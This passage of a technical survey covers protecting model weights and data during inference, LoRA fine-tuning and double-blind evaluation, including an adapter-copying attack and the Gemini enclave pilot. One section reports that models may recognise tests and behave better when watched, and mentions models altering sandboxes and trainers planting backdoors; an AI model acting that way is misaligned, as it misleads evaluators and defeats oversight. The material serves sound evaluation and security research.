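Multiplying the original matrix by (3, 1) also gives (17, 9). The trusted machine then applies the layer's nonlinear function and moves on to the next layer. The mask makes everything the trusted machine sends look random, for the same reason that a single secret share looks random. Without the mask, the untrusted machine could collect enough inputs and outputs of each layer to solve for the hidden weights.

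The untrusted machine might also return wrong answers. To catch them, the trusted machine prepares a secret random combination of the rows of the untrusted part and checks that the returned numbers combine in the same way. With large numbers, a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing.

Jain and colleagues prove that the untrusted machine learns nothing from the exchange beyond the model's input and output and the part of the weights the machine already had. The proof holds however much computing power the machine has, but it assumes that the split is "safe", meaning that the untrusted part is no more help in copying the model than ordinary access to the model's answers. They define this property but don't prove that any particular split has it. They use singular value decomposition as a heuristic and leave the measurements to a companion paper. The proofs cover only running a model,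 not training it, and they concern simple networks of fully connected layers, though Jain and colleagues say the method extends to other layers of the same form.

SLIP does not protect the input, which both machines see. The two machines also have to exchange messages for every layer, so a 32-layer model would need more than two seconds per token over the 70-millisecond link between labs A and B.

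The lab must also prepare a new mask for each use by multiplying it by the untrusted part of every matrix, which is the same work that the untrusted machine does later. The paper's definition of efficiency excludes this preparation, because it covers only the trusted machine's work while the protocol is running. Preparing many masks at once makes better use of the lab's hardware, but the lab still needs enough trusted computing power to do most of the multiplications itself. SLIP therefore makes most sense for a lab whose own machines are idle at some hours and overloaded at others.

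## Fine-tuning one party's model on another party's data

SLIP protects a finished model while it runs. If the owner wants to train a model further on another organisation's data, both the model and the data need protection at every step. Suppose a company sells a service that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, using a public language model and an adapter that the company trained on 4,000 earlier messages. A hospital has 32 messages that its nurses have labelled. The company wants to train the adapter further on these messages, but it may not read them, and it does not want the hospital to get a copy of the adapter.

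### What a LoRA adapter contains

The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so an input h produces hW + hAB instead of hW. For example, if h is (3, 1), A is a column with the entries 1 and 2, and B is the row (0.1, −0.2), then hA is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5 and the adapter adds (0.5, −1) to the output. B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B.

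RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers, has matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 entries, about a million each. If A has four columns and B has four rows, together they have 8,192 entries. An adapter for two matrices in each of the last eight layers therefore has 131,072 entries, which fit into half a megabyte.

### Earlier designs

In offsite tuning, the model's owner sends the data owner an adapter and a compressed approximation of the rest of the model. The data owner uses the approximation to train the adapter, then sends the adapter back. The data owner never shares its samples, but it has the adapter throughout.

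*A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes dividing the model by layers instead. In this design, called SAP, the company gives the hospital the first few layers. The hospital runs its messages through them, adds random noise to the results and sends them to the company, which runs the remaining layers and the adapter. The hospital keeps the labels to itself, so the company sends the model's output back. The hospital compares it with the labels and returns the gradient.

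Where to split the model is a compromise between protecting the hospital's text and protecting the company's model. If the hospital holds only the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, the company can recover the text by matching each list to the nearest token. Giving the hospital more layers makes recovery harder but reveals more of the model. On film reviews, Shen and colleagues report 62% better protection against simulated attacks, with a 1% loss in performance. That result applies only to the attacks they tested, and attacks are improving. *The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on split models that reconstructs text by combining the activations sent forward with the gradients sent back.

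*PrivTuner with Homomorphic Encryption and LoRA* (Li, Yu and Zhao, 2024) uses encryption instead of noise. The hospital encrypts its messages, and the company runs the model and adapter on the encrypted messages. The hospital decrypts the predictions, computes the training error and sends it to the company.

In *SecP-Tuning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use secret sharing and avoid gradients. When they trained all of RoBERTa-large on shares, the backward pass and the weight updates took 73% of the time. In their design, two servers that do not collude hold shares of the model and the messages, and run only the forward pass. The hospital receives the predictions, computes the error and feeds it to a derivative-free optimiser, which tries many variations of a prompt and moves towards those with the lowest error. The prompt is a string of artificial tokens placed in front of every message.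 The hospital keeps it, so this design suits a company that wants to hide its model but does not mind the hospital owning the tuned part.

### Copying an adapter from one batch

In SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning, the data owner sees results that depend on the company's secret weights. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results are enough to copy an adapter, using a version of SecP-Tuning that they had changed to tune the company's adapter instead of the hospital's prompt.

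The attacker follows the protocol and saves the results it receives. It then attaches its own adapter to the same public model and adjusts the adapter until the model reproduces the saved results from the same inputs. An active attacker also adds 512 public sentences to each batch to collect more results. It still counts as semi-honest because the protocol lets the data owner choose its inputs.

The company's adapter had been trained on 4,000 examples before it was trained on the data owner's 32. The task, SST-2, was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how often the copy and the original gave the same answer after a single training step. Hidden representations are the activations the adapted layers output, and logits are the model's raw scores for each label.

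| Design | What the data owner sees | Copy from an ordinary batch | Copy with 512 added sentences | Data owner's own model, trained without the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | hidden representations | 99.2% | not reported | 90.6% |
| PrivTuner | logits | 93.2% | 97.8% | 90.6% |
| SecP-Tuning, as changed | logits | 91.0% | 94.3% | 88.1% |

Xie and colleagues summarise the result for logits as about 94% agreement with the original model, but a model that the data owner trains alone on its 32 examples already agrees on about 90% of sentences. The danger of logits comes from the added sentences, because logits from ordinary batches raise agreement by only two or three points. On the hardest of the four tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, logits from ordinary batches gave a worse copy than the data owner's own model.

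The attack doesn't need the added sentences if the attacker sees hidden representations. A batch of 32 samples then gives the attacker at least 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 numbers to match, compared with 64 from the logits for two labels, or 1,088 with the added sentences. The copy made from hidden representations was 90.6% accurate, about the same as the original, while the data owner's own model reached 86.4%. One training step in effect gave the data owner the benefit of the company's 4,000 examples.

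This is consistent with the protocols' security proofs, which show only that the data owner learns nothing beyond its agreed output. In these designs, that output includes the results the data owner sees at every step, and the proofs do not cover what it can work out from them. This is the second gap that Lindell warned about, and it is easy to miss when the revealing output is an intermediate value nobody asked for.

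### Training entirely on shares

VeilTune closes this gap by running the whole training step on secret shares. The hospital and the company each run one server.

1. The hospital runs the first 16 layers on its own messages. It can do this alone, because those layers are public and contain no adapter.
2. The hospital splits the resulting activations and its labels into shares, and the company splits its adapter.
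3. The two servers run the last eight layers on the shares and end up with shares of the logits.
4. They compute the gradients, working backwards through the same eight layers. At the logits, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so a prediction of 0.7 for the right label gives −0.3.
5. They update the shares of the adapter.
6. After the last step, the hospital sends its share of the adapter to the company, which puts the two together. The hospital receives nothing.

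The servers multiply with Beaver triples and replace nonlinear functions with polynomials and comparisons, as they would to run a finished model. Training is harder because it produces much larger and much smaller numbers, and an error in one step carries over into the next.

The small numbers come from the optimiser, Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. With 16 fractional bits, the smallest positive number the shares can represent is about 0.000015. A gradient of 0.001 has a square of 0.000001, which rounds to zero, and dividing by its root would make the step enormous. In one run, 91% of the averages of squares fell below the limit. VeilTune therefore multiplies every gradient by 8,192 before the update. The 0.001 becomes 8.192 and its square becomes about 67, which is large enough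 to represent, and the factor of 8,192 cancels when Adam divides.

The large numbers come from the rare errors that occur when each server truncates its own share. Such an error shifts a result by about four billion, and a training step contains millions of products in which one can occur. The damage is easy to recognise, since normal gradients are around one or smaller and corrupted ones reach about ten million. The servers compare every gradient with 10 and compute a secret bit, which is 1 if all of them pass. They then set each weight to

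old value + bit × (new value − old value)

If the old value is 0.50 and the new one is 0.52, a bit of 1 gives 0.52 and a bit of 0 keeps 0.50. Neither side learns which steps had no effect. On one task, accuracy was 65.7% with this check and 52.7%, near chance, without it.

The check discards about 10% of the steps when the texts average 17 tokens, and half of them at 100 tokens. If the share of usable steps halved with every further 100 tokens, only about one step in a thousand would be usable at 1,000 tokens. Long documents would therefore need an exact method of truncation, which requires more communication.

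### What it costs

Xie and colleagues trained the adapter for RoBERTa-large on two servers with one A100 GPU each. They used two network settings, a fast one with 3 gigabits per second of bandwidth and a round-trip delay of 0.8 milliseconds, and a slow one with 200 megabits per second and a delay of 40 milliseconds. Each training step used a batch of 32 texts.

| | Film-review sentences (SST-2), 17 tokens on average | Yelp reviews, 100 tokens on average |
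|---|---|---|
| One step, fast network | 59.6 seconds | 283 seconds |
| One step, slow network | 664 seconds | 3,029 seconds |
| Traffic per party and step | 25.9 GB | 136.9 GB |
| Run of 150 steps, fast network | 2.5 hours, 3.9 TB | 11.8 hours, 20.5 TB |
| Accuracy, compared with ordinary training | 86.4% against 86.7% | 90.3% against 92.0% |

The loss of accuracy on the other two tasks was 0.6 and 1.5 points. The dealer's random material adds 6.8 GB per step on SST-2, or about a terabyte per run, and the timings exclude it.

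SecP-Tuning took 8.8 hours and 14.2 TB on SST-2, on different machines from VeilTune's. Its accuracy on that task was slightly higher, at 88.1%, but VeilTune was 5.3 points better on average over the four tasks. The comparison weakens the case for avoiding gradients. VeilTune's backward pass takes 9.5 of the 59.6 seconds, because the servers save the values they need from the forward pass. A derivative-free optimiser saves those seconds but needs many more forward passes. SecP-Tuning tries 20 candidates in each of up to 400 steps, while VeilTune finishes after 150 steps.

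VeilTune requires a public base model, because the hospital runs two thirds of it. It also requires a dealer that colludes with neither party, and both parties have to follow the protocol. The company learns the length of each message unless the hospital pads them all to the same length. The proof covers only the training. The company can still study the finished adapter for traces of the messages, and a hospital that later uses the service can train an imitation of the model on the service's answers.

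### From an adapter to a whole model

A batch of 32 texts with 17 tokens each, or 544 tokens in total, took 59.6 seconds, which is about 9 tokens per second. At that speed, training a large model this way on a trillion tokens, slightly fewer than were used to train Covenant-72B, would take roughly 3,500 years.

The estimate leaves out several things that would increase the training time. The servers ran only eight layers on shares, and they updated 131,072 numbers instead of the whole model. The other weights were public, so multiplying by them needed no messages. RoBERTa-large is also about 200 times smaller than Covenant-72B. Faster links, larger batches and parallel work would reduce the time. A thousand pairs of servers could in principle process the trillion tokens in three and a half years, but only for this small model and its adapter.

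The same speed can be acceptable for training adapters. The 32 examples in the SST-2 test filled exactly one batch, so the servers went over all of them at each step, up to 150 times. A hospital with 3,200 short messages could go over them three times in 300 steps of 32 messages, which would take about five hours.

### Fine-tuning under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption needs no dealer, and the data owner does not have to stay online. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a client sends encrypted text to a server, which trains a LoRA adapter without decrypting anything. LoRA helps more here than in ordinary training because the base weights stay unencrypted, and multiplying encrypted data by unencrypted numbers is 4.6 times as fast as multiplying it by other encrypted numbers. The method also replaces softmax with a function that needs no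 division and no search for the largest score.

They used a two-layer BERT-style model on eight consumer GPUs. Training all the weights would take 67.1 hours for one pass over CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. With LoRA and the simpler function, it takes 16.5 hours. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the same design by packing many texts into each encrypted block. On one H200 GPU, a batch of 16 takes 650.6 seconds, compared with 5,238 seconds for the earlier method.

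At 128 tokens per text, including padding, FELID processes about 3 tokens per second through two layers. VeilTune processes 9 tokens per second through eight wider layers on the fast network, but fewer than one on the slow network. Multiplied by the number of layers, the two speeds are roughly equal on the slow network. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports using the method for a single training step of a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, in which a server applied the public weights to encrypted data.

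But these systems do not solve the company's problem. In both FELID and the system from Rho's team, the server stores the adapter encrypted under the client's key, so only the client can read it. Rho and colleagues also say they do not address the theft of model weights. Their approach fits a hospital that wants its own adapter but has no hardware to train it.

### Enclaves for data and model owners

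An enclave can keep the base model secret as well. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes Citadel++, a Nokia Bell Labs system for one model owner and several data owners.

1. Everyone encrypts their data, model or training code and uploads it to ordinary cloud storage.
2. They give their keys to a key service in an enclave of its own, which releases them only to training enclaves that pass attestation.
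3. One enclave per data owner computes gradients from that owner's data.
4. Another enclave adds up the gradients and updates the model.

The training code can stay secret too. Trask and colleagues let the other side see the secret code with sensitive lines redacted, whereas Citadel++ assumes that the code is malicious and isolates it in a process that can communicate only with the open-source part of the system. The system gives the code a clean file system and starts a new process for every training step, so the code cannot collect data over time.

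The gradients could still leak secrets to the model owner's updating code, so another enclave sends each data owner's enclave a random mask to add to its gradients. Suppose three hospitals have gradients of 4, 7 and 1 for some weight, and receive the masks 50, −30 and −19. The updating code receives 54, −23 and −18, which look random. Their sum is 13, while the true sum is 12, because the masks add up to 1 instead of 0. This difference is deliberate noise that limits what the sum reveals about any one patient. If the model owner colludes with the first two hospitals, they can subtract 4 and 7 from 13, but the remaining 2 is the third hospital's gradient plus all the noise.

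The locked-in process and its integrity checks add less than 24% to the running time, and the percentage falls as models grow. Chen's team measured speeds up to 543 times those of earlier privacy-preserving systems on CPUs, and up to 113 times on GPUs. But they assume that nobody breaks the enclaves, and they published before the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026.

### Choosing a method

The parties should first agree on who may hold the finished adapter. If the data owner may hold it and the base model is public, the data owner can train it alone, or on a rented server under homomorphic encryption. If the base model is secret, offsite tuning or a tuned prompt may be enough, provided the model's owner accepts what is revealed by the imitation model used in offsite tuning or the predictions used to tune the prompt.

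If the adapter has to stay hidden from the data owner, the parties should reject any design that shows the data owner a value computed from the adapter during training. VeilTune reveals no such value, and it is practical for a public base model, short texts and a few thousand samples if both parties can agree on a dealer. For a secret base model, long documents or a large data set, they will need an enclave on machines that neither party owns.

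## Evaluating a model without exposing weights or test questions

Testing a model is a good first use for an enclave that holds real secrets from both sides, because only a score has to be released. In 2026, Google and several outside evaluators ran such a test on a commercial model. It was double-blind, meaning the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions.

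### How a benchmark loses its value

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Contamination occurs when its questions get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. If it has also memorised 200 of the answers, it gets those right and 60% of the other 800, so it scores 68% without being any more capable.

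In a 2026 study cited by Trask and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this inflation grows with both the amount of contamination and model size. A leaked benchmark can therefore distort a ranking even if every model has seen the same questions.

Evaluators can leak test data just by running their tests. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of the papers, researchers may have sent test data through interfaces that did not rule out training on it. The survey counted 4.7 million exposed test items from 263 benchmarks.

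Contamination is also hard to detect afterwards. One method tests whether a model picks the original question from among several paraphrases suspiciously often, but it works poorly in languages where the paraphrasing software is bad. Searching for a question's exact text would miss cases where the model saw it only in translation. Rajore and colleagues conclude that evaluators need to prevent leaks instead of looking for them later.

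Even if the test questions stay secret, a lab can inflate its score by testing many variants of a model and publishing the best one. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that one leading lab had privately tested 27 variants this way on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. To prevent this, an evaluator has to control how many times the lab can run the test.

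### The trial of 2024

PySyft is open-source software that lets organisations run approved programs on data they cannot see. OpenMined, a non-profit, has been developing it since 2017, and in 2024 tried it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately small test. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public collection of biology questions stood in for the institute's secret data. The test ran in a secure enclave on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

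The model and the data each had a mock version, a fake with the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mocks and submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use the real assets. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the code and rules. The enclave then received the real assets, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the machines, and their own work took up the other 96% of the time. The test had only five questions, so it cannot show how a large evaluation would perform. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes each side's ability to approve or refuse every computation as a success.

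The researcher could still see GPT-2's full architecture, which a lab would want to hide in a real test. Participants also found that the process involved too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without showing the certificates behind it.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), which is separate from the similarly named *Attestable Audit* (2026), added a way to make the result public. In its prototype, an enclave in Amazon's cloud runs a benchmark and publishes a signed result in a public registry, so users can check that the model they are using passed. Running the benchmark this way cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary CPU.

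Neither project put two organisations' real secrets into an enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes doing so as the central milestone, which the 2024 trial did not reach.

### The Gemini pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind had piloted evaluations that exposed neither the model's weights nor the test questions. Trask and colleagues give the details in a technical report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models.

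For the pilot, AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts per language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They were written to elicit hate speech, material about self-harm, or help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. Their writers had signed strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its own working groups. Singapore's institute brought its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

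Trask and colleagues set out the following procedure:

1. **Agree the job.** The lab gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. **Launch the enclave.** One party starts it, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it.
3. **Check its certificate.** Each party asks for a signed hash of the software in the enclave and compares it with the value it expects.
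4. **Exchange mock versions.** The lab can upload a fake model that takes the same inputs as the real one, and the evaluator a fake benchmark. Each side develops its code using the other's fake. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. **Upload code and assets.** Each party sends these into the enclave over an encrypted connection. It may black out sensitive lines of code.
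6. **Approve each other's code.** Each party downloads the other's code, with the blacked-out lines still hidden, reads the rest and sends its approval to the enclave.
7. **Run.** The enclave runs the code only if both parties have approved it.
8. **Release the results.** The enclave sends them to whichever party or parties the two sides have chosen. The parties then shut it down.

The mock versions matter because programs are hard to fix inside an enclave. If the evaluator's code crashes, the error message might contain part of a secret prompt or a detail of the model, so neither side can simply read it. The double approval in step 7 also limits repeated testing, because a lab that wanted to try 27 variants would need the evaluator's consent for each run.

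The enclave ran on a single machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one 80 GB H100. These specifications reveal a little about the model's size. If the model ran entirely on the GPU, its weights had to fit into 80 GB, so at one byte per weight it has fewer than 80 billion weights.

In the final step, the model's answers, rather than just a score, left the enclave in encrypted form. AVERI decrypted them, and its own staff graded them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined. Google gave away little by releasing the answers, because any paying customer can get answers from the same model. A lab would have to be more careful with an unreleased model, since its answers can help someone imitate it.

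### How strong the protection was

The pilot used real secrets, but in some respects its protection was weaker than in the 2024 trial.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret |
| Questions | five public rows | unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's secret prompts |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft, which had no part in the test | Google, which also owned the model |
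| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Model code | visible to the researcher | partly hidden and unchecked |
| Published results | time taken | no scores or running times |

Trask and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. The evaluators needed protection from Google, which both owned the model and provided the cloud service. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google could in principle have vouched for the wrong software without colluding with Intel.

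The evaluators also had no fully independent way to check the enclave's operating system. Its source code is open, outsiders have validated its build process, and Google publishes the expected hashes. But the build requires private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can repeat it and confirm that the published source produces those hashes.

AVERI also had no way to inspect or check the proprietary functions that Google could not remove from its inference code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

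How serious these gaps are depends on what an evaluator fears. The most likely leak is accidental, from a server log into a training set. The pilot protects well against that because the prompts never reach an ordinary server in readable form. It protects much less well against deliberate cheating by Google, though Google would have had to subvert a security product that it sells to other customers, which is harder and riskier than reading a log.

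A neutral cloud provider would remove most of this problem, especially if the evaluators checked the chip's signature themselves, but the lab would have to send its encrypted weights to another company's machines, quite possibly a competitor's. Google avoided that risk by hosting the test itself, so the evaluators had to trust Google more.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety. They quoted Nvidia's figure of less than 5% overhead, which later measurements roughly support. Rajore and colleagues measured about 1% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports 6.7% for GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights.

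Legal agreements and code review were the pilot's main bottleneck, and they recur whenever the model, the code or the evaluator changes. This bottleneck will matter more as outside audits become routine. Illinois, for example, now requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The long-term goal is a standard process that needs almost no human effort, with a sign as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

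Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help test models for dangerous skills such as hacking. If a model tried to alter its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop. That would require the system to keep measuring its software during the test, not only at launch.

### Tests that need a model's internals

A double-blind test of answers cannot reveal what a model would do if it did not suspect it was being tested. Many recent models can recognise an evaluation, and they may behave better during one. A model sometimes writes this suspicion in its reasoning, where an evaluator can read it, but it may also act on a suspicion it never writes down. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals to deal with both cases.

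One technique is steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers. Suppose two activations in some layer average (2, 5) on obvious tests and (2, 1) on ordinary requests. The difference, (0, 4), is a rough signal for "this is a test". An evaluator can subtract it at that layer, so that (3, 6) becomes (3, 2), and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model starts helping with requests it had refused, its earlier refusals may have depended on recognising the test.

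Steering requires the evaluator to read and alter activations, which labs are reluctant to allow. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a compromise. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator's code reaches it through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which provides signals for analysis but not the weights. A controlled exit limits what the evaluator can take away, which reduces the risk that somebody could reconstruct the model.

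Controlling what leaves the enclave matters because a model's activations contain much more data than its answers. Suppose a model has 40 layers, each 5,120 numbers wide, and an evaluator asks 1,000 questions of 64 tokens. Recording one set of activations per layer for every token produces 64,000 × 40 × 5,120, or about 13 billion numbers. If the evaluator only wants to know how strongly each question triggers the test signal, its code can calculate that inside the enclave and release 1,000 numbers, one per question.

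The paper analyses the remaining risks and describes three ways to set up the system, which distribute trust differently so that more labs might agree to take part. It describes the enclaves as ready for use, but the interface is a detailed design that somebody still has to build and test. The paper calls for a pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar gap across the field between possible and existing secure auditing systems.

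Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested a similar design. It attached vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, to models running in enclaves. The system is meant to let evaluators record activations, steer the model, see which experts process each token, and compute how the output responds to small changes in the input. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe the test on behalf of Tinfoil, which sells the enclave software Pour Demain used.

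The tool worked in enclaves without being adapted to them, but it ran slowly. A GPU normally waits for the CPU to send it hundreds of small instructions for every token. To save time, the software records the sequence of instructions once and then replays it with a single instruction. The tool has to copy out activations between layers, which can't be done during a replay, so it turns replay off. Every instruction then travels separately over the encrypted link between the CPU and GPU.

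| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Replay turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Replay turned off, tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

On GLM-5.1, the enclave added 33.4% when the tool was attached. The full slowdown is larger than these percentages. In the table, the test with both the tool and the enclave takes 4.9 times as long as ordinary use with neither, mostly because replay is turned off. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning it off only for the layers the evaluator wants to observe, but nobody has done this yet.

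Pour Demain also demonstrated its controls on access and on what may leave the enclave. A fair test of those controls would need an AI company's secret model and an evaluator or hired attacker who tries to extract more than the rules allow.

### Federated evaluation in hospitals

When a hospital tests a diagnostic model, the confidential test questions are patients' scans. MedPerf, a platform from MLCommons that Karargyris and colleagues presented in 2023, lets institutions test medical models on their own data without the data leaving the institution.

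In federated evaluation, each hospital receives the model and the scoring program. The scans, the correct diagnoses and the model's output for each patient stay at the hospital. Each hospital returns only its scores, and a coordinator combines them.

This protects the patients but not the model, because a hospital that runs a model on its own computers has a copy of the weights. Trask and colleagues note that MedPerf has also evaluated encrypted imaging models in the enclave service that Google used for the Gemini pilot. An enclave in Google's cloud can hide a model from a hospital, but the hospital then presumably has to send its scans out in encrypted form. A hospital that cannot allow this would need an enclave on its own premises, and the model's owner would have to trust the hospital not to attack the hardware.

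The coordinator also has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose three hospitals test the same tumour detector:

| Hospital | Scans | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Tumours | Tumours found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| East | 200 | 160 | 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| West | 50 | 30 | 60% | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The plain average of the three accuracies is (95 + 80 + 60)/3, or 78.3%. A size-weighted average counts every scan equally and gives (950 + 160 + 30)/1,250, or 91.2%.

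Both figures are correct. The weighted average is the chance that the model is right about a scan picked at random from all 1,250, while the plain average estimates how well it does at a typical hospital. A manufacturer would probably prefer to advertise 91.2%, but a fourth hospital considering buying the detector should focus more on 78.3% and the poor result at West. West's result comes from only 50 scans, so the detector's true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, which is still far below North's.

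Weighting by the number of scans can also give the wrong detection rate. The detector found 52 of the 75 tumours, or 69%. If the coordinator receives only the percentages in the last column and weights them by scans, the result is 86%, because North supplies most of the scans but few of the tumours. Hospitals should therefore send the counts, so that the coordinator can divide the total number of tumours found by the total number of tumours.

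The hospitals could hide their individual counts by adding random masks that cancel out in the total, similar to how the training enclaves in Citadel++ mask gradients. The coordinator would then learn that the detector found 52 of 75 tumours, but not that it missed 15 of 25 at West. In a safety test, that failure may be the most important finding, so it is worth asking the hospitals whether they need to keep their separate scores secret.

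### Private benchmarking with cryptography

TRUCE, a system from Microsoft Research India, compared the main options in 2024. It lets a model's owner and a benchmark's owner choose among five arrangements:

- The benchmark's owner sends the questions to the model's owner and trusts it not to train on them.
- The benchmark's owner runs an open model on its own machines, and everyone else trusts it to report the score honestly.
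- Both owners send their assets to a third party that they trust.
- Both send their assets to an enclave.
- Each owner runs a server, and the two servers compute the results under MPC.

For the MPC option, Rajore and colleagues used SIGMA, the function-secret-sharing system that FuseFSS later improved on. They ran all their tests on public models and data, using H100 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud and a fast link (24 gigabits per second) between the two servers. Each time below is their average time per question, measured on ten inputs, multiplied by the number of questions in the test.

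| Model | Questions | Trusted third party | Enclave | MPC | Data sent under MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,821 | 2.5 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 40 minutes | 1.4 TB |
| VGG16 (images) | 10,000 | 5.5 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 55 minutes | 3.2 TB |
| Airavata (Hindi) | 5,010 | 42 seconds | 42 seconds | 17 hours | 76 TB |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 5,153 | 4.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 18 hours | 199 TB |

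Rajore and colleagues describe the overhead of MPC as "tractable", and it is for a test of this kind. An evaluator can wait 18 hours for a result that will stay useful for a year. Sending the data for the Llama test would cost about $4,000 at two cents per gigabyte, the price Huang and colleagues assumed for a dedicated cloud connection.

But these figures cover one pass per question, and the AILuminate prompts call for written answers, which need one pass per token. At 12 seconds per pass, a 200-token answer would take about 40 minutes and 1,000 such answers about four weeks, though both would take less time if later passes reused work from earlier ones. Current commercial models are also much larger than Llama 2.

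The MPC option also requires both sides to know the model's architecture and to follow the protocol. An enclave can hide the architecture and detect if someone replaces the agreed software. That makes the enclave the better choice for a lab with a large secret model, if both sides can agree on a host. MPC is worth considering for a small model and short answers, if the two sides distrust every possible host more than they distrust each other.

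### Checking the quality of secret questions

Secret questions create a problem for the lab as well. Researchers can find and report mistakes in a public benchmark, but outsiders can't check a secret one for wrong answers, ambiguous questions or bias towards certain models. A lab that gets a bad score may reasonably ask for proof that the test was sound.

Rajore and colleagues suggest that an independent auditor read a random sample of the benchmark's questions. If 5% of the questions are bad, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore be confident that at least 95% of the benchmark is good. The method is less useful when bad questions are rarer. If 1% of the questions are bad, a sample of 100 misses all of them 37% of the time.

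The auditor learns 100 questions, which is a small loss for a benchmark of 12,000 but a large one for a benchmark of 500. If the auditor only needs an automatic check, such as a search for duplicates, the parties can run it in the enclave and release only the verdict.

A dishonest evaluator might replace bad questions with good ones after seeing which question numbers the auditor has picked. To prevent this, the evaluator first publishes a commitment for every question, a short cryptographic fingerprint that reveals nothing about the question but would not match if anyone changed it. The auditor then chooses the sample and checks each question it receives against its fingerprint.

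The evaluator could also pass the audit with one set of questions and test the model with another. Software in an enclave can detect this by comparing the questions it receives with the published fingerprints before the test starts. Under MPC, no single machine sees the questions, so the evaluator has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the questions match the fingerprints without revealing anything else about them.

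## Checking that each party did its share correctly

Each party to a joint computation does some of the work on machines that the others cannot see. The others can check that work with the same kinds of fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs that are used to check that an evaluator kept to its chosen questions.

### What can go wrong

A participant may do less than it promised. In low-communication training, for example, it could train for 3 steps instead of 30 and send back an enlarged pseudo-gradient. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a company that sells AI services can run a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than it advertises, skip part of a customer's fine-tuning data or leave out a promised privacy step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that a malicious trainer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only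 certain inputs trigger.

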